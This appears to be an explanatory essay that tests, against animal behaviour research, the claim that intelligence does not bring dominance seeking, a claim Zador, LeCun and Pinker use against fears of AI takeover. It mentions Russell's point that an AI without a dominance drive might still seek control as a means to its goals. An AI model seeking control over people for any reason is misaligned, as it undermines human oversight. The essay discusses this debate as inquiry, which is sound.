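# Does dominance seeking rise with intelligence across animal species?

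## The claim, and what dominance and intelligence mean in animals

In animal behaviour research, one animal is dominant over another if it gains and keeps control of resources or mating by force or threat. Researchers have described dominance in insects, crustaceans, fish, birds and mammals, and in many species an animal's rank correlates with its health, number of offspring and lifespan. Whether more intelligent animals seek dominance more is a question for comparative biology that now also figures in debates about whether highly capable AI would try to take control from humans. Some prominent researchers in those debates have argued from animal evidence that intelligence and the urge to dominate are separate traits.

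The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun made that argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They wrote that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". They describe intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and argue that the goal itself comes from another source. In animals that source was natural selection, which built instincts for survival and reproduction into even the simplest nervous systems. They argue that because AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, they never needed a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

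Zador and LeCun give only brief animal evidence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies or a ruling matriarch, while the males live in looser groups and often fight, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance, though the males occasionally fight over them. From "these and other observations" Zador and LeCun concluded that dominance seeking is more closely associated with testosterone than with intelligence, and added that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

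The comparison between the sexes matters more here than the choice of species. Bull and cow elephants have much the same brain, but if the essay describes them correctly, bulls fight for rank and cows do not. So something besides intelligence must affect dominance seeking. Intelligence may still affect it too, just as height and weight are correlated even though two people of the same height can differ a good deal in weight.

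Horns do not make a ram want to fight, but in many hoofed mammals the horned males are the ones that fight over females, because selection for winning fights favours both horns and the readiness to use them. If intelligence is similar, it could go with dominance seeking across species without causing it. Zador and LeCun come close to granting this when they write that intelligence was key to social dominance among our primate ancestors, but they deny that intelligence produces dominance seeking.

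Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, had argued along similar lines in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015). He wrote that stories of machine takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He attributed the goals of despots and serial killers to natural selection, which shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits" in one species of primate, and found it telling that few prophets of AI imagine it developing "along female lines". He put the point more carefully in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, in a passage reprinted as Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, where he wrote that human reasoning "comes bundled" with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is a competitive process. This argument differs from the one about elephants and is safer. If biologists found that clever animals do dominate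 more, Zador and LeCun would lose their examples, but Pinker could reply that evolution had tied dominance to intelligence and that an engineer need not. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker stood by calling most scenarios of AI doom preposterous.

LeCun repeated his view at a conference near Delhi in February 2026, but explained it differently. According to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026), he said that humans want to dominate because they are social animals who crave prestige, and that machines would want to dominate only if people hardwired the desire into them. Sociality and testosterone are both plausible alternatives to intelligence as the source of dominance seeking, but they predict different things. If group living is the source, solitary species should show little dominance seeking. If testosterone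 is the source, males should compete whether or not they live in groups, as the largely solitary male orangutans in the 2019 essay do.

### What counts as dominance

Everyday English uses "dominance", "power" and "leadership" almost interchangeably. *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies* (Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 121 primate species, offers usable definitions. Power, the broadest term, is the ability to make others behave in particular ways. Leadership is the kind of power that gets a group to do something together, such as move, forage, hunt or fight its neighbours. Another kind of power is control over resources and reproduction. An animal that gets this control by force or threat has dominance, while one that gets it by holding something others want and cannot take by force has leverage. The paper's examples of sources of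 leverage are skills, information and, when a male cannot force a female to mate and has to bargain, her fertilisable eggs.

Leverage matters here because intelligence might help an animal gain it. An elephant that remembers a distant waterhole, for example, has knowledge that the rest of the herd cannot take by force. If intelligent animals gain influence mainly in this way, a researcher who counts fights will miss it and judge the species to be more equal than it is. Similarly, the claim that female Asian elephants have neither clear hierarchies nor matriarchal leadership combines two observations about different kinds of power, and either could be true without the other.

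Dominance in this sense is also a relation among animals that live in the same society, so it doesn't include human control over cattle or wolves. The Scientific American essay moves from machines replacing humans as the "dominant" form of life to rank among elephants, but evidence about rank within a species may not apply to relations between different kinds of creature.

Both Pinker and the 2019 essay rely on the idea that females mostly lack the urge to dominate, which fits primates badly. Huchard and colleagues had counts of contests between males and females for 151 populations. Females won more than 90 per cent of the contests in 20 populations, males did so in 25, and neither sex had so large an advantage in the other 106. Being male is therefore a poor proxy for seeking dominance. These results don't rule out a hormonal explanation, since in some species where females compete hard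 with one another, the females have partly masculinised bodies or physiology.

None of these terms refers to what an animal wants. Zador and LeCun wrote about a dominance drive, a motive to outrank others that is rewarding in itself, as distinct from winning contests to get food or mates. The glossary has no entry for such a drive, which is reasonable because field observers record outcomes. *A comparison of dominance rank metrics reveals multiple competitive landscapes* (Levy, Zipple and colleagues, 2020) describes the long-running study of wild baboons at Amboseli in Kenya, in which a baboon wins an encounter if it displaces another, or if it makes only aggressive or neutral gestures while its opponent makes only submissive ones.

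When a baboon walks up to a fruiting bush and a second baboon leaves, an observer records a win for the first, whether it wanted the fruit, wanted to dominate the other baboon, or hardly noticed it. The second baboon arguably produced that result by leaving. A hierarchy built from such records could therefore reflect low-ranking animals' fear as much as high-ranking animals' desire for dominance.

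Observers have to infer motives from further evidence. If an animal fights only for what the fight will bring, it should fight less when food is plentiful and mates are absent. If winning is rewarding in itself, the animal should give something up for the chance to beat a rival even when nothing else is at stake. Some definitions obscure this difficulty by including a purpose that no observer sees. The biologist Lee Dugatkin, in *Pandering to an audience of ravens and spying like a fish* (2023), defines power in animals as the ability to direct, control or influence others "in order to control access to resources". The distinction also matters for the argument about machines, because an agent with no dominance drive might still seek control to help achieve its other goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made roughly this objection to LeCun in 2019.

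### How researchers measure a hierarchy

A dominance hierarchy is a ranking of group members that researchers work out from who yields to whom. They start with a table that has a row and a column for every animal, and each cell holds the number of times the row animal beat the column animal. Norwegian zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe published the first of these rankings, or "peck-orders", for domestic hens in 1922. Strauss, DeCasien and colleagues (2022) gathered published tables into *DomArchive*, a public archive of 436 datasets from 135 species, with more than 243,000 recorded interactions. They also calculated several measures of each hierarchy's shape.

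Linearity is how far a hierarchy forms a single order without circles, a circle being a case where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The usual measure is Landau's index, from 1951:

h = 12 / (n³ − n) × Σ (V − (n − 1)/2)²

Here n is the number of animals in the group, and V is the number of group-mates an animal dominates, meaning it beats them more often than it loses to them. The average V in a group is always (n − 1)/2, so the sum measures how widely the values of V spread around that average. The factor in front scales the result so that a perfectly linear hierarchy gives 1.

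For four animals, the average is 1.5 and the factor is 12/60, or 0.2. If the animals dominate 3, 2, 1 and 0 others, their squared distances from the average are 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25, which add up to 5, so h = 0.2 × 5 = 1. If one animal dominates the other three and those three beat each other in a circle, the counts are 3, 1, 1 and 1, the squared distances add up to 3, and h = 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

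If coin tosses decided which animal in each pair was dominant, the average value of h would be 3/(n + 1) for a group of n animals, which is 0.6 for four animals and 0.27 for ten. Comparing raw values between a species with small groups and one with large groups therefore partly measures group size. Even a perfect line among four animals is weak evidence that the order isn't due to chance, because their six pairs can come out in 64 ways and 24 of those are perfectly linear. With six animals, the smallest group that Strauss and colleagues admitted to the archive, the chance of a perfect line drops to about 2 per cent.

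Triangle transitivity, another measure in the archive, avoids the problem by scoring trios. It is the proportion of trios without a circle, rescaled so that chance gives 0 and perfect order gives 1. In the group with counts of 3, 1, 1 and 1, three of the four trios are without a circle. Random outcomes would also leave three quarters of trios without a circle on average, so the group scores 0.

Steepness measures how reliably the higher-ranked animal wins, which linearity leaves out. Researchers give each animal a David's score, which sums up its tendency to win, and then take the slope of the line through the scores from top rank to bottom. When every pair in the group has met, the normalised score is the sum of the animal's win rates against each of the others. The table compares two groups of four animals. In the steep group the higher-ranked animal of any pair always wins, and in the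 shallow group it wins 60 per cent of the time.

| | Steep group | Shallow group |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Score of B | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Score of C | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Score of D | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Linearity (h) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Steepness | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Both hierarchies are perfectly linear, but in the shallow one the lowest animal still wins four in ten encounters with the highest, so life at the bottom is presumably quite different. "More dominance" therefore has no single meaning. Neither linearity nor steepness reflects how often animals fight or how badly they hurt each other, and a group that squabbles all day can match one that squabbles once a week on both measures.

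Strauss and colleagues warn that steepness and the version of Landau's index in the archive both come out too low when many pairs never interact during the study. Animals that seldom quarrel will have more such pairs, so their hierarchies will look less linear and less steep partly because the observers had less to record.

The archive has other problems for comparing species. Researchers often published one table out of many, sometimes because it was unusual. In a study of 31 flocks of willow tits, more than 90 per cent had linear hierarchies, but the published tables showed the nonlinear exceptions that the study was about. Strauss and colleagues also found their material largely by searching for work that used hierarchy statistics or phrases such as "linear dominance". This is a sensible way to collect hierarchies, but it is poor for finding out how many species lack them, because few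 people calculate linearity for a society in which no animal yields to another.

The degree to which one sex dominates the other also varies within a species. Among the populations that Huchard and colleagues compared, female patas monkeys won between 0 and 61 per cent of their contests with males. Some groups of talapoins, a small African monkey, have shown strict male dominance, others strict female dominance, and others neither. Contests between the sexes made up 47 per cent of all contests on average, and the many studies that rank males and females separately leave them out.

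Studies of individuals can use either ordinal or proportional rank. Ordinal rank is an animal's position in the hierarchy, such as first or fifth. Proportional rank is the share of group-mates that it outranks, which Levy and colleagues compute as 1 − (rank − 1)/(n − 1). The fifth male in a group of five has a proportional rank of 0. If four weaker males join, he is still fifth, but his proportional rank rises to 0.5. Whether his position has improved depends on what the males compete for. Only one or two female baboons are likely to be fertile on any given day, however large the group, so his access to mates depends on how many males outrank him. Proportional rank may matter more for food if a bigger group ranges over more land and so has more to eat.

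Levy and colleagues re-examined 20 traits that earlier Amboseli studies had linked to rank. For 15 of them, either ordinal or proportional rank predicted the trait clearly better than the other. Ordinal rank was the better predictor for every male trait, while the female traits split evenly between the two. An earlier study of the same baboons had found that proportional rank predicted a female's risk of injury and ordinal rank did not. A researcher who pools groups of different sizes to test whether clever animals rank higher could presumably get a different answer depending on which kind of rank they use.

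### How researchers measure intelligence

Measuring intelligence across species is harder, and the measures disagree more. The simplest is brain weight. Large animals have large brains partly because they have large bodies to run, so many researchers use relative brain size, which compares an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. In Harry Jerison's formula for mammals, the expected brain weight in grams is 0.12 times the two-thirds power of body weight in grams. A 3.3-kilogram capuchin monkey with a 52-gram brain has about 1.9 times the expected brain weight, and a 120-kilogram gorilla with a 480-gram brain has about 1.6 times. The capuchin therefore ranks higher on relative brain size, although the gorilla's brain is nine times as heavy.

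Ranking animals by neuron count changes the order again. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her collaborators dissolve brain tissue into a uniform suspension and count the cell nuclei in samples of it. An African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's, but its cerebral cortex has only about a third as many neurons, because most of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams, and the part that corresponds to the cortex has around 1.2 billion neurons, roughly as many as that capuchin's cortex. An essay on clever animals that do not dominate could rank elephants first or somewhere in the middle, depending on which of these measures it used.

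Behavioural tests are closer to what people mean by intelligence, though each one covers only a small part of it. In a common test of self-control, an animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal passes if it still goes round to the end instead of bumping into the side, where it can now see the food. Evan MacLean and colleagues compared 36 species on self-control tasks in 2014 and found that absolute brain size predicted the scores better than relative brain size did, which favours absolute size, at least for this ability.

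In a test battery, researchers give the same animals many tasks, such as ones on memory, quantity, tools or social cues, and check whether those that do well on one do well on the rest. Unlike brain measurements, the scores depend on how well a task suits the species. A puzzle that needs fingers favours monkeys, and one that must be solved by sight may underrate a species that relies on smell. An animal may also score low because it is frightened or not hungry.

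Some researchers compare species' intelligence by counting published reports of clever behaviour in the wild instead of testing animals. Reader, Hager and Laland did this for primates in 2011 and included tactical deception in their count. Deception is a reasonable sign of intelligence, but primates often use it to get food and mates without stronger rivals noticing. If a researcher compared such a score with a measure of dominance, part of any correlation would arise because both measures include competition.

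Researchers and writers disagree about whether species differ in one general ability at all, and this bears on the choice of measure. Pinker, in the Popular Science extract, calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", each suited to particular problems. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues for a general factor of cognition across animal species, citing the primate study by Reader and colleagues, MacLean's study and later work. He suggests that this factor may be close to a simple function of the number of neurons. The primate study supports him, since the several kinds of clever behaviour tended to occur in the same species. MacLean's study supports him less, because its tasks all test self-control and so cannot show whether self-control goes with other abilities. If Pinker is right, "smarter species" is shorthand for a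 list of separate abilities, and dominance might go with only some of them. It is therefore prudent to check which measure each study used, and to trust a pattern more when it holds across different measures.

Animals with small brains can also learn about their rivals and use what they learn. Dugatkin describes experiments by his former student Ryan Earley on swordtails, two-inch fish whose brains would fit on the head of a pin. Earley put a male behind tinted glass, where he could watch two others fight without being seen. When the watcher later met the winner, he kept as far away as he could. He went after a loser that had given up quickly but was much more careful with one that had held out. To do this, a fish needs only to remember who fought hard and adjust its own behaviour, so Dugatkin's name for them, "spies", makes them sound cleverer than the result requires. But the fish still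 acquire useful information about rivals and apply it in pursuit of a goal, which is how Zador and LeCun define intelligence.

### Three questions in place of one

The claim that intelligence does not bring dominance seeking could mean at least three things: that smarter species do not show more dominance, that smarter individuals do not rank higher, or that raising an animal's intelligence would not make it seek dominance more. Some of these could be true and others false, and testing each requires different evidence.

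Elephants and orangutans, which are clever but lack strict hierarchies, provide only limited evidence about the pattern across species. They are counterexamples to the idea that intelligence always brings dominance, but hardly anyone holds that idea, and a correlation can exist despite many exceptions. Showing that there is no correlation also requires small-brained species with strict hierarchies, such as Schjelderup-Ebbe's hens, and enough species of every kind to tell whether the exceptions outweigh the cases that fit.

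The right way to test the claim is a phylogenetic comparison, a statistical comparison of species that allows for shared ancestry. Related species resemble each other because they inherited the same traits, so a dozen macaque species are not a dozen independent tests. (Huchard and colleagues found this kind of family resemblance in how far one sex dominates the other.) Steeper or more linear hierarchies in species with larger brains or better test scores would count in favour of a link. The link should also hold up once the analysis includes social ecology, meaning the conditions that shape competition: how food, mates and shelter are spread, who lives with whom, and which sex leaves home. An estimate close to zero, with a narrow margin of error, would count against a link. So would a link that disappears when the analysis includes group size, though less clearly, because life in large groups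 may itself have favoured both bigger brains and stricter ranking. An estimate with a wide margin of error, from a handful of species, would count neither way.

Among individuals, the main difficulty is telling whether cleverness or rank came first. If high-ranking birds solve more puzzles, cleverness may have helped them rise, or rank may have given them first access to the apparatus while the others hung back. Convincing evidence that cleverness raises rank would come from a study that tested animals alone, before they had met, and then found that the better performers rose in the new group even when age, sex and fighting ability (what decides who would win an escalated fight, such as size, weapons or allies) were equal. If the test scores did not predict rank in a decent-sized sample, the answer would be no. Even a clear yes would be weak evidence about motive, because clever animals might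 win more of the contests they would have entered anyway. Zador and LeCun's remark that the seekers of power are rarely the smartest people is also about individuals, but it concerns who seeks power rather than who gets it, and rank does not separate the two.

Only an experiment can show whether more intelligence causes more dominance seeking. Researchers would have to improve cognition in some animals and not in others, by breeding, genetic change, drugs or upbringing, and then compare how many contests the animals start. Counting wins could mislead, because a smarter animal may win more often without being keener to compete. An increase in contests started, with body size, hormones and general activity unchanged, would count against Zador and LeCun's view. Better learning with no change in how often the animals challenge each other would support it. Their positive proposal would gain support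 if a dose of testosterone increased challenges without affecting learning. The improved animals might also start more contests only when there is food or a mate to win. Their dominance drive would then be no stronger than before, but greater intelligence would still have led them to seek control more.

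## Why animals compete for rank: the theory

An animal that starts a contest may win food, a mate or shelter, but it may also be injured. Since the 1970s biologists have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when natural selection favours taking that risk. John Maynard Smith and George Price began this work in 1973 by asking why animals show restraint in contests. Male red deer, for example, have dangerous antlers but settle many disputes by roaring and pushing. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had argued that such restraint helps the species survive. Maynard Smith and Price looked for an explanation based on how it helps the individual animal reproduce.

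Their answer rests on the evolutionarily stable strategy, a rule of behaviour that no rare alternative can displace once nearly every animal in the population follows it. Biologists usually illustrate the idea with the hawk-dove game, which Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) set out in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*. The game is often credited to the 1973 paper, but Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, point out that this is not strictly correct. Maynard Smith and Price simulated a more elaborate set of five strategies and favoured the "retaliator", which fights dangerously only if its opponent does.

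### The hawk-dove game

Two animals of the same species compete for a prize that gives the winner V extra offspring. An animal playing hawk fights until its opponent retreats or one of them is injured. An animal playing dove only displays, and it leaves if the other one fights. An injured animal has C fewer offspring. The table shows the average change in offspring for the animal named on the left.

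| | Opponent plays hawk | Opponent plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

Suppose a share p of the population plays hawk. A hawk then averages p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V per encounter, and a dove averages (1 − p)V/2. When C is larger than V, the averages are equal at p = V/C. If hawks are rarer than that, they do better than doves and leave more offspring. If they are more common, they injure each other so often that doves do better. The population therefore settles at p = V/C, either as a mixture of hawks and doves or as identical animals that each play hawk that fraction of the time. If the prize V outweighs the injury C, every animal should play hawk.

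With C = 10, a small prize and a large one give these results:

| | V = 2 | V = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable share of hawks | 20% | 80% |
| Encounters in which both animals fight | 4% | 64% |
| Average payoff per encounter | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average payoff if no animal ever fought | 1 | 4 |

In this example, making the prize four times as valuable makes serious fights sixteen times as common, and the added injuries cancel out all of the extra value, so the average animal gains nothing. They cancel exactly because of the numbers chosen here, but whenever the prize's value (V) is between half the harm from an injury (C) and all of it, increasing V leaves the average animal worse off.

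Intelligence does not appear in the formula. The animal need not understand the payoffs either, since natural selection removes the rules that leave fewer offspring. Some of the most violent contests in nature are between insects. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death, because at most one can inherit the colony and the loser has no later chance to breed. Male fig wasps that emerge inside the same fig also fight dangerously, and Leimar and McNamara cite a comparison of species in which injuries were worse where fewer females emerged per fig. The theory predicts dangerous fighting when the value of winning now is large compared with anything the animal could expect later, as it is in both cases.

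### Where intelligence could enter

The basic game explains fights but not ranks, because all its animals are equally strong. Maynard Smith and Parker added differences between the contestants, such as fighting ability or how much each has to gain. If both animals know about the difference, the stable outcome is usually that one persists and the other retreats at once. The weaker animal could in principle be the one that persists, but Maynard Smith and Parker give reasons why this is unlikely in nature. In a group of unequal animals that meet repeatedly, settling contests this way would produce a hierarchy with little serious fighting. Fights escalate when the contestants are unsure which of them is stronger.

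Better judgement is therefore one way intelligence matters, and it should make serious fights rarer. It isn't clear how much intelligence this judgement takes. According to *Cognition in contests* (Reichert and Quinn, 2017), many recent studies suggest that animals assess only their own condition and give up when they reach their limit. Biologists also disagree about whether comparing oneself with an opponent is mentally demanding. Reichert and Quinn argue that cognition, like size, is often part of fighting ability, but acknowledge that little evidence links cognition to fighting ability in individual animals.

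Animals could also learn from other animals' fights. In transitive inference, an animal that knows A beats B and B beats C concludes that A would beat C, without having seen them meet. Doi and Nakamaru (2023), in *Heuristics Facilitates the Evolution of Transitive Inference and Social Hierarchy*, simulated how this ability evolves in groups of 10 to 50 animals, where winning added 4 to an animal's payoff and losing a fight subtracted 30. Some of the simulated animals remembered only their own fights, while others also drew inferences from the fights of a few group-mates. The animals that drew inferences usually took over, because they settled who should yield to whom sooner and avoided damaging fights. However, in groups of 35, animals that followed four group-mates did about as well as animals that followed everyone. If this is right, living in a hierarchy favors some social intelligence,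 but the benefit of having more soon levels off.

Bystanders can also make animals more aggressive. Baker, Dall and Rankin (2012), in *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict*, added bystanders to the hawk-dove game. These bystanders retreat from an animal that won its last encounter and fight one that lost, much as Earley's swordtails did. Winning therefore helps an animal in later encounters, even when the immediate prize is trivial. In general, both aggression and serious fights become more frequent than in a population without bystanders. The main exception is among very close relatives, where doves take over. The later benefit of winning is one way selection might favour a dominance drive, but the model contains no motives and cannot show that selection does so.

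Intelligence might also increase competition by helping an animal recruit allies. If an animal has a chance w of winning a fight, it does better to fight a hawk than to retreat when w is greater than C/(V + C). With C = 10, it needs an 83 per cent chance of winning to fight over a prize of V = 2, but only a 56 per cent chance when V = 8. An ally that raises its chance from 50 to 70 per cent would therefore make the large prize worth fighting for, but not the small one. So the ability to recruit allies might increase competition for large prizes and make little difference for small ones. But some alliances need little planning. Young hyenas, and the young of many macaques and baboons, take a rank close to their mother's because relatives support them.

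### Food, mates and defendability

The value of a prize depends on how food or mates are spread out, as well as on how much there is. Suppose an injury harms an animal as much as 200 fruits would benefit it. If 100 fruits hang in one small tree that a single animal can guard, V is 100, and half the animals should be willing to fight. If the same fruits lie scattered over the forest floor, each contest is about one fruit, so the stable share of hawks falls to one in 200, and both animals should fight in only one encounter out of 40,000. Biologists use the term "defendability" for whether an animal can monopolise a resource, which it can do with clumped food but not with scattered food. The clump must also be small enough to guard, because a very large tree may have room for the whole group to feed.

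The same reasoning applies to mates. Stephen Emlen and Lewis Oring argued in 1977 that a male can monopolise females more easily when they live close together and become fertile one at a time. If the females are scattered, or all become fertile at once, he cannot keep his rivals away from them, however strong he is.

Primatologists built these ideas into what they call the socioecological model. They began with females, on the reasoning that food mainly limits how many young a female can raise, while access to mates limits a male. Richard Wrangham proposed in 1980 that related females stay together because as a group they can drive other groups away from good feeding sites. Carel van Schaik argued in 1989 that predators are the main reason primates live in groups at all, and that the distribution of food then determines how the members compete. In contest competition, a strong animal can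 keep others off the food. In scramble competition, each animal eats what it reaches first, so rank is of little use. In 1997 Elisabeth Sterck, David Watts and van Schaik combined these arguments into a set of predictions:

| Contests over food within the group | Contests over food between groups | Predicted relations among females |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | No strict hierarchy; females may move to other groups |
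| Weak | Strong | No strict hierarchy; females stay with their relatives |
| Strong | Weak | Strict, linear hierarchy; females stay and support relatives |
| Strong | Strong | Hierarchy with more social tolerance; females stay and support relatives |

The last prediction depends on leverage. High-ranking females need the others' help against neighbouring groups, so they cannot afford to treat them too badly.

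Squirrel monkeys fit the model well. Carol Mitchell, Sue Boinski and van Schaik compared two species in 1991. In Peru the monkeys fed in fruit patches worth contesting, and the females formed hierarchies and stayed in their birth group. In Costa Rica the patches were small, the monkeys seldom fought over food, and the females had no clear hierarchy and left their birth group. The two species are close relatives and presumably differ little in intelligence, so food better explains why only one formed clear female hierarchies.

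Other cases fit less well. In a 2008 critique, Bernard Thierry described ecological determinism in primate research as a "lost dream". Macaque species with broadly similar ways of life range from very strict to very tolerant, and closely related species tend to share a social style, which suggests that much of it is inherited from common ancestors. The model usually assumes that leaves are too evenly spread to fight over, but this failed for some Hanuman langurs, whose high-ranking females do gain more food. It is also hard to measure how defendable food is without looking at how much the animals quarrel over it, and a test that does so is circular. The model also explains little about power between the sexes. Izar, Fernández-Bolaños and colleagues (2021) found in *Female emancipation in a male dominant, sexually dimorphic primate under natural conditions* that this power varies with the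 proportion of males in capuchin monkey groups. These are good reasons to doubt that food alone determines rank relations, but they point to ancestry and group composition as further causes and give no particular support to intelligence.

### Winner and loser effects

Animals of equal strength can still end up with different ranks, because fighting changes later behaviour. An animal that has won a fight is often more likely to win its next one, even against a stranger, and an animal that has lost is more likely to lose again. *Female Dominance over Males in Primates* (Hemelrijk, Wantia and Isler, 2008) lists evidence of these winner and loser effects in insects, crustaceans, fish, amphibians, reptiles and mammals, including humans. After a defeat, stress hormones often rise and testosterone falls. High-ranking animals may therefore have more testosterone partly because they have been winning,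 which complicates Zador and LeCun's proposal that dominance seeking goes with testosterone.

Even fruit flies remember defeats. In experiments that Reichert and Quinn describe, flies that had lost five fights in a row to the same opponent still did worse 24 hours later. A drug that blocks the production of new proteins, which long-term memory requires, removed this lasting effect but not the short-lived effect of losing.

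Charlotte Hemelrijk's computer model DomWorld shows what such effects can do in a group. Its agents move about a flat surface and follow a few rules:

1. An agent that sees others at a distance keeps near them, and one that sees nobody turns to look for company.
2. If another agent comes within four units, the agent estimates whether it would win a fight. It attacks only if it expects to win.
3. Its chance of winning depends on its "dominance value" compared with its opponent's. In the standard version the chance is its own value divided by the sum of the two.
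4. The winner chases the loser, which turns and flees. The winner's value then rises and the loser's falls by the same amount, and the change is larger when the result was a surprise.

If two agents each start with a value of 16, each has an even chance of winning. With the intensity of aggression set to 1, the winner moves to 16.5 and the loser to 15.5, so the winner has about a 52 per cent chance in a rematch. If an agent with a value of 16 beats one with 32, which should happen a third of the time, each value shifts by two thirds of a point, compared with one third if the favourite wins. Repeated fights can turn small differences into a hierarchy.

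The intensity setting represents how violent fights are, and it multiplies every change in value. The simulated groups resemble strict macaque societies at high intensity, which represents biting, and tolerant ones at low intensity, which represents threats and slaps. The programmer can therefore turn one kind of society into the other without making the agents cleverer. The agents are programmed to attack neighbours they expect to beat, and the hierarchy is a by-product. They do not seek rank, and the model contains no food for them to compete over.

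DomWorld also makes the surprising prediction that females outrank more of the males in groups with a larger proportion of males, provided that males start with twice the females' dominance value and fight much more intensely. The males in these groups fight each other more often, so the losers drop in rank and some females end up above them. Hemelrijk and colleagues found the predicted pattern across 22 primate species, and Izar and colleagues found it in six wild groups of capuchins. These findings are good evidence that the model captures something real, but they don't prove that winner and loser effects are the cause. For example, males might instead let females win in exchange for mating when females are scarce.

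The agents are also less simple than they seem, because they know an opponent's dominance value before attacking. A real animal would have to learn this from a fight or judge it from size or behaviour. Doi and Nakamaru report that Brent Lindquist and Ivan Chase analysed records of hens and found that winner and loser effects did not fit the data well, and that the birds seemed to pay close attention to fights between others. So a species may not use the simplest mechanism that can produce a hierarchy.

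### Hierarchies in animals with small brains

A strict hierarchy does not require a large brain. Hens form one, and so do several invertebrates with much smaller brains. Paper wasp queens that start a nest together form a hierarchy, which the Italian zoologist Leo Pardi described in the 1940s, and the top-ranked wasp lays most of the eggs. Elizabeth Tibbetts and colleagues later found that paper wasps can also pass a test of transitive inference, so it is risky to assume that an ability needs a large brain because it sounds advanced.

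Crayfish that live together form hierarchies too, and physical strength strongly affects their rank. Viateur, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Size-Dependent Agonistic Interaction Patterns in Juvenile Male Swimming Crabs*, mention an experiment in which small crayfish with intact claws beat larger ones whose claws were restricted. In their own study, they put four young male crabs, weighing about 70, 45, 25 and 15 grams, into each of 12 tanks. The two largest crabs fought most fiercely. When the largest met the smallest, the smallest usually gave way without physical contact. This fits Maynard Smith and Parker's theory, which predicts that an obvious difference in fighting ability should settle a contest without a fight.

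The spotty wrasse, a New Zealand reef fish, forms a hierarchy based on size almost at once. Quertermous, Kamstra and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural and neural correlates of social hierarchy formation in a sex-changing fish*, placed fish of different sizes in 11 groups of five. A clear order appeared in the first observations, except between the third and fourth fish, which took slightly longer. When the researchers later removed the top fish from seven of the groups, the second-ranked fish began to act as the dominant one within the half-hour of video they analysed. High rank can bring an unusually large benefit in this species, because when a group loses its male, the dominant female can change sex and take his place.

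Dominance does not require group living. The brown ghost knifefish, a South American electric fish, is solitary and competes for good shelters outside the breeding season. For *Electrocommunication signals indicate motivation to compete during dyadic interactions*, Raab, Bayezit and colleagues (2021) put pairs of these fish in a tank with one superior shelter and several worse ones. The larger fish won 30 of the 37 contests they analysed. Both sexes competed, and females paired with a smaller male won six of nine contests. A staged meeting in a tank cannot show how often the fish would seek each other out in a river. Still, the results are some evidence against LeCun's suggestion that a wish to dominate comes from being a social animal, and against the idea that it belongs mainly to males.

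Animals with very small brains judge opponents, remember defeats and take over when a higher-ranking animal disappears, so contests for rank and control of resources do not require high intelligence. This supports Zador and LeCun's view, but it leaves open whether dominance is more common, or takes different forms, in more intelligent animals.

### The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis

One influential theory gives a reason to expect dominance seeking to rise with intelligence. Alison Jolly in 1966 and Nicholas Humphrey in 1976 argued that the difficulties of social life favoured intelligence in primates more than the difficulties of finding food did. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten collected the arguments in their 1988 book *Machiavellian Intelligence*, which gave the hypothesis its name. An animal in a stable group competes with the same rivals every day. If it can remember who supports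 whom, choose useful allies and hide its intentions, it will get more food and mates. Its descendants then face cleverer rivals, so selection for intelligence continues. Over many generations, species with more competition inside their groups should become more intelligent.

In this theory, competition causes intelligence, so even strong evidence for the theory would not show that intelligence makes animals want to dominate. But the same process could preserve both traits, as it does with a ram's horns and his readiness to fight.

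The hypothesis also does not clearly predict that clever species will have steep hierarchies. If the strongest animal always wins, animals gain little from politics, though weak ones have good reason to be cunning. Subordinate chimpanzees prefer to look for food that a dominant rival did not see being hidden. Reichert and Quinn also cite a study of three monkey species in which subordinates kept the location of food from dominant animals, but less effectively in the species with stricter hierarchies. Three species are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest that researchers looking for a link should measure alliances and deception as well as the steepness of hierarchies.

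The Machiavellian and ecological accounts can both be true. Defendable food may cause competition, which may then favour intelligence. A correlation between dominance and intelligence would not show this, because food could produce each of them separately. Ripe fruit, for example, grows in trees that a few animals can guard, and finding those trees at the right time takes a good memory. Piling food in one place and seeing the same monkeys start to fight would not show it either, because both accounts predict the fighting.

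A better test would compare species that eat similar food in similar places but differ in competition for some other reason, such as how easily males can monopolise mates. If competition favours intelligence, the more competitive species should be cleverer, especially at keeping track of rivals and allies. If the difficulty of finding food matters instead, the species should be about equally clever. Another test is to study solitary animals that depend on patchy, hard-to-find food. They should be more intelligent if foraging is the main cause of intelligence than if rivalry within groups is.

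## Statistical comparisons across many species

Suppose a biologist measures brain size and hierarchy steepness in twenty species, ten from each of two families. Every species in family A has a large brain and a steep hierarchy, and every species in family B has a small brain and a shallow one. On a graph the twenty points slope upwards, and the slope would be highly significant in an ordinary statistical test. But the species in each family may share both traits only because their common ancestor had them. If brain size and steepness are unrelated within each family, all the evidence for a correlation comes from one difference between two ancestors, which biologists call a contrast. One contrast cannot establish a correlation, because a straight line can be drawn through any two points.

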